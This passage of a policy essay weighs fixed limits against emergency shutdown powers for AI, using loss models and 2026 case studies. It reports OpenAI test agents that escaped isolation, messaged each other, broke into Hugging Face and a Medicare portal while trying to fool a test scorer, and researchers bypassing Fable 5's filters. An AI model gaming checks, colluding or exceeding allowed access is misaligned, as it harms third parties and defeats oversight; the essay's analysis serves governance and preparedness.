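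Reviewers may also need to commit in advance to how they will decide. Earlier economists had shown that a reviewer gains nothing from such a commitment when evidence is perfectly accurate and the person presenting it wants the same outcome whatever the facts. Silva (2020), in *The Importance of Commitment Power in Games with Imperfect Evidence*, shows that commitment can help when the evidence can be wrong. Evidence about what an AI system can do is often wrong, so a legislature has a reason to write the standard of proof into the statute instead of leaving it to a reviewer under pressure.

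The statute also has to define an emergency, either precisely or in general terms. Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) treats this as a choice between settling the law's meaning in advance and settling it case by case. A rule, such as a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, is harder to write but easier to apply than a standard, such as the FRONTIER Act's "imminent catastrophic risk", which has to be interpreted in each case. Kaplow argued that rules are better for situations that come up often, because writing one rule settles many cases, and that standards are better for rare and varied situations. Rules therefore suit routine audits and standards suit AI emergencies, although companies will find it harder to predict how officials will apply a standard.

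### How well the models fit AI

Economists can fit models of inflation to decades of data. *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, by Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, estimates that a central bank does much more damage if it cannot commit itself than if it keeps to an inflation target. Nobody has comparable data for AI crises. If *p* is the chance of a crisis each year, the escape clause in the first example is better than the strict rule as long as *f*, the share of calm years in which officials are wrong, is below 3*p*/(1 − *p*). That limit is about a third if *p* is 10 percent, but only about 3 percent if *p* is 1 percent. Informed people could easily disagree about whether *p* is 1 or 10 percent, and so about whether to have the clause.

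The models also assume that the official has the private information. In AI, the developer usually knows more about a system than the official does, and it may profit from a waiver. An honest official who relies on a developer's account of a rival country's capabilities or a new system's safety may unknowingly pass on an exaggeration. The cost of 10 would not prevent this, because it deters only officials who know they are abusing the clause.

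Another assumption is that each period starts afresh. Amador and colleagues extended their result to many periods, but only for shocks that are independent of one another. A central bank that allows too much inflation one year can usually bring it down later, though with some harm to the economy, and the public can judge it by its record. If officials suspend a limit on AI training, a more capable model exists afterwards, which may help its developer build the next one. Restoring the limit would not undo this. There may also be too few AI emergencies for the public to learn whether officials use the clause honestly.

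The calculation changes most if a mistake can do permanent harm. Suppose each mistaken suspension also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an irreversible loss of 20,000, for example because someone steals the weights of a dangerous model. The expected loss per mistake then rises by 200, from 30 to 230, and the expected loss under the clause becomes 0.5 + 218.5*f*.

| Share of calm years that officials mistake for a crisis | Expected loss with recoverable mistakes | Expected loss with a 1 in 100 chance of irreversible harm |
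|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 percent | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| 2 percent | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| 5 percent | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| 10 percent | 3.4 | 22.4 |
| 20 percent | 6.2 | 44.2 |

The strict rule still has an expected loss of 5, so it is now better than the escape clause once officials are wrong in more than about 2 percent of calm years, down from 16 percent. Full discretion becomes far worse than either, with an expected loss of 209.

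The AI model could be just as dangerous if officials allowed it in a real crisis. If the benefit of 100 doesn't already account for that danger, each correct suspension brings a loss of 210 and a gain of 100. The clause then has an expected loss of at least 10.5, so the strict rule is better even if officials never make a mistake.

A supporter of waivers can reply that refusing one might also cause irreversible harm, such as losing a war. If suspending the limit in a crisis were worth 10,000 instead of 100, the strict rule would have an expected loss of 500 a year, and even a very careless escape clause would be better. Expected-loss arithmetic can't settle this argument, because people who fear a dangerous AI system more than a foreign rival will use different numbers from people who fear the rival more. But both sides need to estimate the worst case, and small differences in its probability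 can matter more than anything else in the model.

With stop orders, the greater danger is usually failing to act. A mistaken order may interrupt service for a developer and its customers for some weeks, while failing to issue one could cause permanent harm, so a legislature should generally tolerate more mistakes when officials stop a system than when they loosen a limit. But an unlimited power to stop systems has drawbacks too. *Pandemic Lockdown* (Moser and Yared, 2020) studies a government that would like to promise limits on future lockdowns so that businesses keep investing. That promise is time inconsistent, so businesses have reason to doubt it. An AI developer might likewise spend less on a useful system if it feared officials would shut it down too readily.

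Uncertainty can also make a legislature postpone the choice of a limit. Haubrich and Ritter (1995), in *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules*, model a government that can adopt a strict rule now or later but cannot undo it once adopted. In their numerical example, the rule is better than permanent discretion, yet the government prefers to wait in about 30 percent of years because a large shock has made flexibility temporarily valuable. Raising the variance of the shocks by a tenth increases this share to about 35 percent. A legislature unsure about AI might likewise wait for more evidence before limiting training, but a developer might build a dangerous AI system in the meantime. The model does not include this risk, because a government that waits a year can adopt the same rule and get the same protection from it.

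## How AI emergencies differ in speed and kind

A crisis can start weeks before anyone in government hears about it, but in the formal models officials notice it when it arrives, even if they sometimes misjudge it. Most emergency law grew out of pandemics, bank runs, nuclear accidents and, more recently, cyberattacks. AI emergencies differ from each of these in ways that affect what an emergency power can achieve.

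| | Pandemic | Bank run | Nuclear accident | Conventional cyberattack | AI emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed of onset** | Weeks to months | Hours to days | Seconds to days | Minutes to months | Hours for an attack by agents, years for growing dependence |
| **Detection** | Clinics and laboratories, late if carriers have no symptoms | The bank sees withdrawals at once | Plant instruments at once, outsiders perhaps later | Often days or weeks after entry | The developer's logs, if someone checks them |
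| **Attribution** | Pathogen known quickly, origin perhaps never | Obvious | Usually obvious | Slow and often disputed | Sometimes only the developer can match an attack to a model |
| **Reversibility** | Deaths are permanent | Mostly reversible, with loans and guarantees | Contamination can last for decades | Victims can rebuild systems but not recover secrets | Developers can withdraw hosted models but not published or stolen weights |
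| **Who holds the controls** | Governments, and the public through its behaviour | Central banks and deposit insurers | The plant's operator, under a regulator | Victims, software suppliers and hosting companies | The developer and its suppliers of computing power |
| **Who has the expertise** | Health agencies and universities | Banks and their supervisors | Operators and regulators | Security companies and some agencies | Mostly developers, with a few outside evaluators |

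Bank runs can be as fast as an attack by AI agents. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day. They could act so quickly because they knew which bank was failing, had already examined its accounts and had staff who could take it over. A legislature could give an AI regulator the same legal power, but the regulator would still need the knowledge and the staff. Nuclear law deals with a similar problem by putting government inspectors inside plants. The nearest equivalent for AI would be the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit, but they would not have an inspector's legal powers.

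Knowing who caused an emergency matters more for some responses than for others. In May 2017 a security researcher largely stopped the WannaCry computer worm on its first day by registering a web address that its code checked. He had no official authority and did not know who had released the worm. The US government publicly blamed North Korea seven months later. By contrast, officials cannot order a developer to shut down a model if they don't know whose model it is.

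### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, and had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

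The dates come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent exchanging messages with others, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff on call trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken control of a shared software server, and take it offline |
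| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again through a different flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
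| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The attack was quick. The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face early on 11 July, and within 12 hours they were running their own commands on its servers. More than 90 percent of the agents using the message board at that stage joined in. The slowest stage was the two weeks between the alert of 27 June and the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

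A government power to order a shutdown would probably not have shortened those two weeks. OpenAI already had the right to stop its own test, and no official knew there was anything to stop. A reporting duty would have helped only if its deadline were short. If California's ordinary 15-day deadline had applied to the compromise that staff discovered on 5 July, the report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

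A fixed limit might have done more, such as a statute requiring a developer to suspend a test when agents get past their restrictions and to resume it only after an independent reviewer approves. That would have taken the decision of 27 June away from the staff on call. It might still have failed, because OpenAI fixed the flaws it found on 5 July, and the agents got out through one that nobody knew about. A reviewer looking at the same repairs could easily have approved the restart.

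OpenAI took another seven days after the attack ended to discover its own role. Faster attribution would have protected OpenAI, whose agents were still breaking into its internal systems on 19 July. It would not have saved Hugging Face, since activity had already fallen sharply on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues attribute the fall to many agents reaching the end of their runs and to the attack producing little that helped them cheat.

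Wijk and colleagues spent six days in total at OpenAI and focused on 7 to 13 July. Their work did not cover the earlier warnings or OpenAI's response. Outsiders therefore know more about what the agents did than about what OpenAI's managers knew in June. The main source on what the managers knew is OpenAI's report.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the attack with the help of AI, then tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take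 days.

In one emergency, OpenAI's model needed to be stopped while Hugging Face needed a model with fewer restrictions. Hugging Face faced no legal obstacle, only private companies' policies, but a strict limit on published weights could have left it without an alternative. Hugging Face does not see this as an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It recommends that organizations choose and check a capable model they can run themselves before they need it.

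### The Australian Medicare portal

The second incident did less damage, but OpenAI and the Australian government took far longer to deal with it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read internal files as well as public ones. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records, and that the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

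OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, 84 days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* make it possible to divide the delay into parts.

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in until OpenAI documents it | 18 June to 12 August | Up to 55 days |
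| From then until OpenAI emails the agency | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email until staff look at it | 10 to 11 September | About 35 hours |
| From then until the portal goes offline | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
| From then until the prime minister's office hears | 15 to 19 September | 4 days |

(The break-in took place on 19 June in Australian time, so a strict local count would be a day shorter.)

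The first stage, when apparently nobody knew about the break-in, was the longest. OpenAI found it during a review of billions of past agent runs that began after the Hugging Face attack. A deadline for reporting incidents usually starts when the company learns of one, so most of these 55 days would have passed before even a very short deadline began. A duty to monitor agents while they work might have shortened that time.

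A reporting law could have shortened the second stage. In ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". Checking made sense because a false alarm would waste the government's time, but OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning on the first day. With a 24-hour deadline, the agency would have heard in mid-August. During the delay, anyone else who found the flaw in the portal could have exploited it.

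Services Australia, which ran the portal, needed no new legal authority to take it offline. OpenAI had sent its warning to a public tip mailbox that attracted hoaxes and that staff checked once a day. Staff then spent several days confirming that the warning was real. A phone line answered around the clock might have saved more time than a new emergency power. A stop order against OpenAI would have come too late, because the agent had finished its task in June.

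The emails also show that officials wanted to control publicity. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to commit to announcing nothing without mutual agreement. He may have wanted time to secure the portal. However, a law that requires companies to report privately to officials can still leave the public uninformed, so it would need a separate rule about when to inform the public.

### What preparedness studies recommend

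Governments often prepare for emergencies by ranking risks by likelihood and impact. The UK put an influenza pandemic at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its plans did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that governments should instead identify what they would need to be able to do across many different AI crises.

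They start with 28 scenarios involving loss of control, concentration of power, biological weapons or cyberattacks. They then list 65 capabilities, each of which pairs an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each capability and scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions:

- Does the capability meet a need in this scenario?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
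- Would the response fail without it?

The rater also scores effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. A capability counts as "no-regret" in a scenario if it applies, scores at least 2 for effectiveness, and scores no more than 2 for side effects. Governments can then rank capabilities by how many scenarios they qualify in, without estimating how likely each scenario is.

The team rated 13 capabilities and judged that a government would have to prepare all but one in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13, with no substitute for any of them. A legislature that grants a power to order shutdowns supplies only one of those 12. If each of the 12 works nine times in ten and they fail independently, the chance that all of them work is 0.9¹², or about 28 percent.

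Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most methods. But the team judged that mobilizing institutions could decide the outcome in only 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing a deployed model. Good organization seems to help a little in almost every scenario, while the power to contain a model seems to help much more in a smaller number of them.

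These results are tentative, and Mengesha and colleagues treat their rankings as such. At most two people rated each capability, and the team chose the most severe scenario when several fitted the same description. Their method also does not identify when a government should invoke a power, so it cannot help a legislature write a trigger for one.

Their practical advice depends less on the scores. They want governments to name a lead institution for each type of crisis and to check, before one occurs, that they have working relationships with laboratories, suppliers and allied regulators. In the Medicare case, the lead agency concentrated on the technical problem, and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on day nine, after a minister's aide asked whether anyone had told it.

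The RAND Corporation, a US research organization, has studied loss of control. In *The Case for AI Loss of Control Response Planning and an Outline to Get Started* (2025), Boudreaux and colleagues argue for planning the response before such an event happens. Mengesha and colleagues consider this work deep but limited to one type of crisis. In another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer considers ways to counter a rogue system that had already spread around the world, including shutting down the internet, setting off nuclear weapons at high altitude to disable electronics, and releasing another AI to hunt the first. All of them could fail or do enormous harm, which is a strong argument for acting while a single company still controls the model.

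Preparation inside companies matters for the same reason. OpenAI now plans to define which behaviour by its agents requires escalation and who may pause the work, neither of which was clear enough in June. METR has documented 44 incidents of agents misbehaving. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with enough access to run the models and analyse their training data. Such investigations come too late to help with the incident itself, but they could give lawmakers a better basis for choosing triggers.

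### Slow emergencies and the cost of switching off

Some AI emergencies may have no starting date. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces their work and judgement, even if no AI system attacks anyone. A model's dangerous abilities might also grow a little with each update, so no single update looks alarming.

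Emergency powers are poorly suited to gradual change. The stop power in the FRONTIER Act covers only imminent risks, and a risk that builds over ten years may not be imminent until it is too late to reverse. Planners can also miss such risks. Mengesha and colleagues preferred scenarios with clear trigger events, and they point out that the UK's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. A fixed limit could work better. For example, a statute could require every hospital to be able to operate for a week without any one of its AI providers, whether or not anyone had declared an emergency.

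Dependence on AI also makes stop orders more harmful. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which led airlines to cancel thousands of flights and hospitals to postpone appointments. The sudden loss of a widely used AI model could cause similar disruption. It could also disable defences, since organizations like Hugging Face use AI to detect attacks.

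Suppose that switching off a dangerous model would prevent an expected harm of 40, in arbitrary units, and that the disruption would cause a harm of 1 for every percent of essential services that rely on it. If 10 percent rely on it, officials achieve a net benefit of 30 by switching it off. If 60 percent do, the shutdown would cause 20 more harm than it prevents, so they leave the model running. A developer that expects this has less reason to fear a stop order as its model spreads, much as people who built on the flood plain could expect the government to protect them.

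Backups would restore some of that threat. If every service could switch to another provider with half the disruption, the loss at 60 percent would fall from 60 to 30, and officials would again gain by issuing the order. After the 90-minute order to Anthropic in June gave its customers no warning, the law firm Spencer Fane recommended in *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) that companies test their backups. Customers may underinvest in backups, because each pays for its own while everyone benefits from a stop order that officials are willing to use. That would justify requiring backups by law, at least for essential services. But a backup doesn't help much if the replacement model has the same flaw.

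### Whether AI development will suddenly speed up

How much time lawmakers have also depends on recursive self-improvement. Wiblin thinks full recursive self-improvement could arrive as early as summer 2027, and METR's November estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research. After the Hugging Face attack, one of the independent investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

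In September 2026, Cunningham and others found that the feedback loops in AI research are not yet self-sustaining. AI can still speed up research a great deal under these conditions. Suppose people improve an AI system by 10 percent, and each improvement helps the system produce another that is half as large. The improvements are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, which add up to 20. AI has doubled the total, but progress stops unless people contribute something new. If each improvement instead led to one at least as large, the loop would sustain itself until something else ran out, such as chips or time for experiments.

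If each improvement produces another one *m* times as large, and *m* is below 1, the total improvement is the original multiplied by 1/(1 − *m*).

| Size of each improvement relative to the last (*m*) | Total from an initial 10 percent |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 200 |

Progress could therefore accelerate greatly before the loop became self-sustaining, and small changes in *m* matter most when it is already close to 1. A finding that the loop was not self-sustaining in September is less reassuring about the following year, because better models might raise *m*, though harder research problems or a shortage of chips might lower it.

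Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect slower change for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Organizations have to change how they work before they benefit from a new technology, and fields like medicine adopt risky tools cautiously. Factories took around forty years to gain much from electricity, because they first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. If AI follows this pattern, legislatures will have time to observe its effects and correct their mistakes.

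Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, over strict limits on who can have powerful models. They argue that such limits concentrate power in a few companies and can leave defenders weaker. Hugging Face's experience with GLM-5.2 and the modest damage from both incidents of 2026 give that argument some support.

But slow adoption offers little protection from a model that has no outside users. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that drove most of the Hugging Face attack. It was being tested inside one company and caused harm outside it in days, while the wider economy was still adopting much weaker systems. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this was an ordinary security failure that ordinary security rules could address. That is a fair answer for attacks of this size, but it would be less convincing if internal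 models improved much faster than outside defences, since the defenders would then be relying on older systems.

This disagreement affects the choice between fixed limits and emergency powers. If *m* stays well below 1 and adoption is slow, officials can often wait for evidence and respond to incidents as they occur. If *m* could approach 1 within a year, officials would have to notice the change and agree on a response within months or weeks, using measurements that companies mostly keep to themselves. A cap on AI-run research, or Amodei's waiting period between models, would already be in place. These limits would slow research unnecessarily if the acceleration never came, but a legislature can repeal a waiting period more easily than it can introduce one during a self-sustaining acceleration.

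## The US order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government decided that Anthropic's Fable 5 was too dangerous to leave online. It had no fixed limit or emergency power written for AI, so it used export-control law, and within hours Anthropic had switched the model off worldwide. Rozenshtein (2026) describes this in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

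### Three days from release to shutdown

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which included a voluntary scheme for early government access to models. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are two versions of one model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was the public version, with filters that block requests for help with hacking.

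Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around those filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Digital Today reports that the administration had the National Security Agency review the findings and judged the evidence sufficient.

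On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and not a serious threat, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making the wrong decision. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an Anthropic source as saying that the government telephoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller mentioned a "national security threat" but gave no details.

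A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after that deadline had passed, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5. Later accounts, including Spencer Fane's, often give 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to obey the order. If the Anthropic source is right, the 90-minute deadline came from the earlier phone call, and the order itself took effect at once.

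Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model to any country or making it available to any "foreign person" anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which quotes the letter, notes that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

### How an export law became a shutdown order

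The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could also serve a foreign military. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security usually does this by publishing rules, but it can also send a company a private "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. No earlier letter was known to cover every foreigner in the world.

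The law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a *deemed export*. Citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign, so Lutnick's letter left Americans at home free to use Fable 5. But Anthropic could not tell which of its users in the United States were American. As ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* points out, a company can block users by country much more easily than by nationality. Anthropic faced penalties for every mistake and had no time to build an identity check, so it cut everyone off.

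The breadth of the shutdown therefore depended on what Anthropic knew about its customers, not on how dangerous the model was. A company that had already verified every user's citizenship could have obeyed the same letter and kept serving millions of Americans, including any who wanted to use it to break into a hospital's computers. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access. Rozenshtein warns that such controls can exclude some of the researchers a company needs to fix the problem.

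Lawyers disagree about whether using a hosted model counts as an export. The answer depends on what Anthropic is supposed to have exported.

| Supposed export | Whom a control would reach | Fit with existing rules |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle them, but not customers, because the weights stay on the company's servers | Good |
| Particular answers, such as help with building attack software | Foreign users who receive them | Arguable, since the rules cover information needed to develop controlled items |
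| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Doubtful, since the rules have not traditionally covered remote use of software |

Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, so the government needed the broadest of these readings. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a reply from a model as a release of the model's technology, because the user never sees the weights or the code. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

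The government's best reply is that access to a model can transfer some of its technology even if nobody copies a file. In *distillation*, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The Harvard essay responds that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, though with difficulty, yet the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs. That is a fair reading of the rules, but the danger is more than theoretical, since Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of distillation.

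The provisions Lutnick cited also fit the order poorly. One concerns military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but he applied it to Canadians and Germans as well. A Biden administration rule would have put model weights on the control list, which might have given the department a stronger legal basis for part of the order, but the Trump administration had rescinded it in May 2025.

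The letter's legal form also explains why Anthropic was given so few reasons. The bureau does not have to publish an "is informed" letter, consult the public or state its findings. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that no other agency had formally reviewed the order or was required to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but the bureau doesn't need their approval to tell a company that it must apply for a licence.

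Lutnick did explain how Anthropic could apply for a licence, but an appeal would have let someone else decide whether it should have needed one. Congress has exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary agency decisions. This pushes challengers towards the harder argument that the department had no authority to act. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The department lifted the order a week later, which left the court little time to decide whether it was lawful.

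### The terms of return

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and for its own foreign employees. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but returned first, presumably because the government could choose who used it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

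He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three commitments that Anthropic made in return:

- to look for security risks and address them
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government.

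Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, although the filter blocks more of programmers' harmless requests too. Anthropic says that as part of the settlement it promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

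Of Anthropic's promises, only the filter fixes the flaw that Amazon found. Much of the rest concerns models that the company had not yet released. Some of it continued work that the company was already doing with the government, so the order may not have changed much in practice. But the company made these promises while the government was keeping Anthropic's best product off the market, even though early access was supposed to be voluntary.

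Lutnick can reimpose the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so. After the licence requirement ended, Mythos 5 was still limited at first to approved American organizations because Anthropic was agreeing each expansion with the government.

### Was the danger real?

IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a senior White House official who told Politico that officials turned to export controls as "a last resort" after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defends the government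 more calmly, arguing that officials who fear foreigners could obtain a dangerous capability should stop the export first and debate the technical merits later. This makes sense for a hosted model, because a company can restore access but cannot undo an attack.

Anthropic replies that other models already had this capability. It says that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If that is right, an attacker could still find these vulnerabilities after the order by using Kimi K2.7, which comes from a Chinese company. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

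Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion and ran the tests itself, but many outside experts agreed with it. On 14 June, more than 100 security executives and researchers, led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, asked Lutnick to lift the order. They thought the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, according to AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic* (2026). Defenders who used the models lost them overnight, while attackers could keep using whatever tools they already had.

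Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers. Officials may instead have worried about what the next person to find a bypass would get from it, and nobody could have been sure of that three days after the release. Anthropic says the technique gave no access to the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. The government thought otherwise but has not published its evidence.

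Kessler's testimony makes the government's reasoning harder to follow. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members of Congress asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the federal evaluators at CAISI. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI might have formed that view only after the order, or might have thought that the safeguards were strong but had one serious gap. Even a short written finding would have shown what officials believed on 12 June.

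Settling how long the order should last would also have helped. Suppose each day offline does 1 unit of harm to users and Anthropic, and a dangerous bypass would do 50 units a day. If officials put the chance that the bypass is dangerous at 10 percent on the first evening, a day's suspension prevents an expected 5 units of harm, well above the 1 it causes. If a week of tests then lowers the chance to 1 percent, another day prevents only 0.5 units, and officials should restore the model. The order could therefore have been right on 12 June and wrong by 20 June, but Lutnick's letter did not require anyone to review it.

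Nobody can tell whether the order averted any harm. Attackers could not use Fable 5 while it was offline, and it came back with a new filter, so a July without harmful incidents is no evidence of what would have happened in June without the order. Anthropic said on the day of the order that it had heard of no bypass leading to a harmful result, but the model had been public for only three days. The harm caused by the shutdown is almost as uncertain, since it includes any security flaws that defenders missed but might have found with the models.

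### The dispute with the Pentagon

Some people suspected a political motive, because the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts that Anthropic had declined to supply a version of its model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The designation stopped the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued, and the litigation was still ongoing in July, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank.

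Hegseth celebrated the export order in June, writing that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have expelled Anthropic. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). The administration reportedly had no plans at the time to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities, which looks like selective treatment. But later in June it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so hostility to Anthropic can't be the whole explanation. Officials could have dispelled much of the suspicion by publishing a standard and applying it to both companies.

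### What other developers could learn from it

The government had shown that it could stop a hosted model within an evening, and other companies noticed. On 26 June, at the administration's request but with no public order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Sam Altman said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". Kessler told Congress that any company tempted to ignore the June executive order now knows his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models. The threat of another letter thus gives companies some reason to comply with a voluntary scheme.

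A developer that wanted to avoid such a letter would still struggle to know how. Anthropic believes no company can currently make a model immune to every bypass, so each new model will probably have flaws that someone can report. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* raises the question of whether the government can now shut down a laboratory's product every time someone finds one. On 3 August, five senators asked the administration which standards it applies, how it tells an isolated bypass from an unacceptable risk, and how a company can contest a restriction.

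Such uncertainty could also make models less safe. The shutdown began with a report from researchers at one of Anthropic's partners. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing disclosures if these can lead to enforcement. It wants the bureau to restrict a model only after a written finding by CAISI. A company afraid of losing its main product might also discourage outsiders from testing it. Looking harder for flaws before release would serve the company better, but only if it could expect officials to take that effort into account.

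Export controls would also have been little help in the emergency a month later. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so there were no foreign customers to cut off. A similar letter to OpenAI could have barred its foreign employees from using the model, but its American employees could have continued the test.

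## Proposed and existing powers to order a shutdown

Since the Fable 5 order, members of Congress, California's advisers and Anthropic have proposed shutdown powers written specifically for AI. Neither Congress nor California has enacted one, but the European Union has one in its AI Act.

### The proposals and their status

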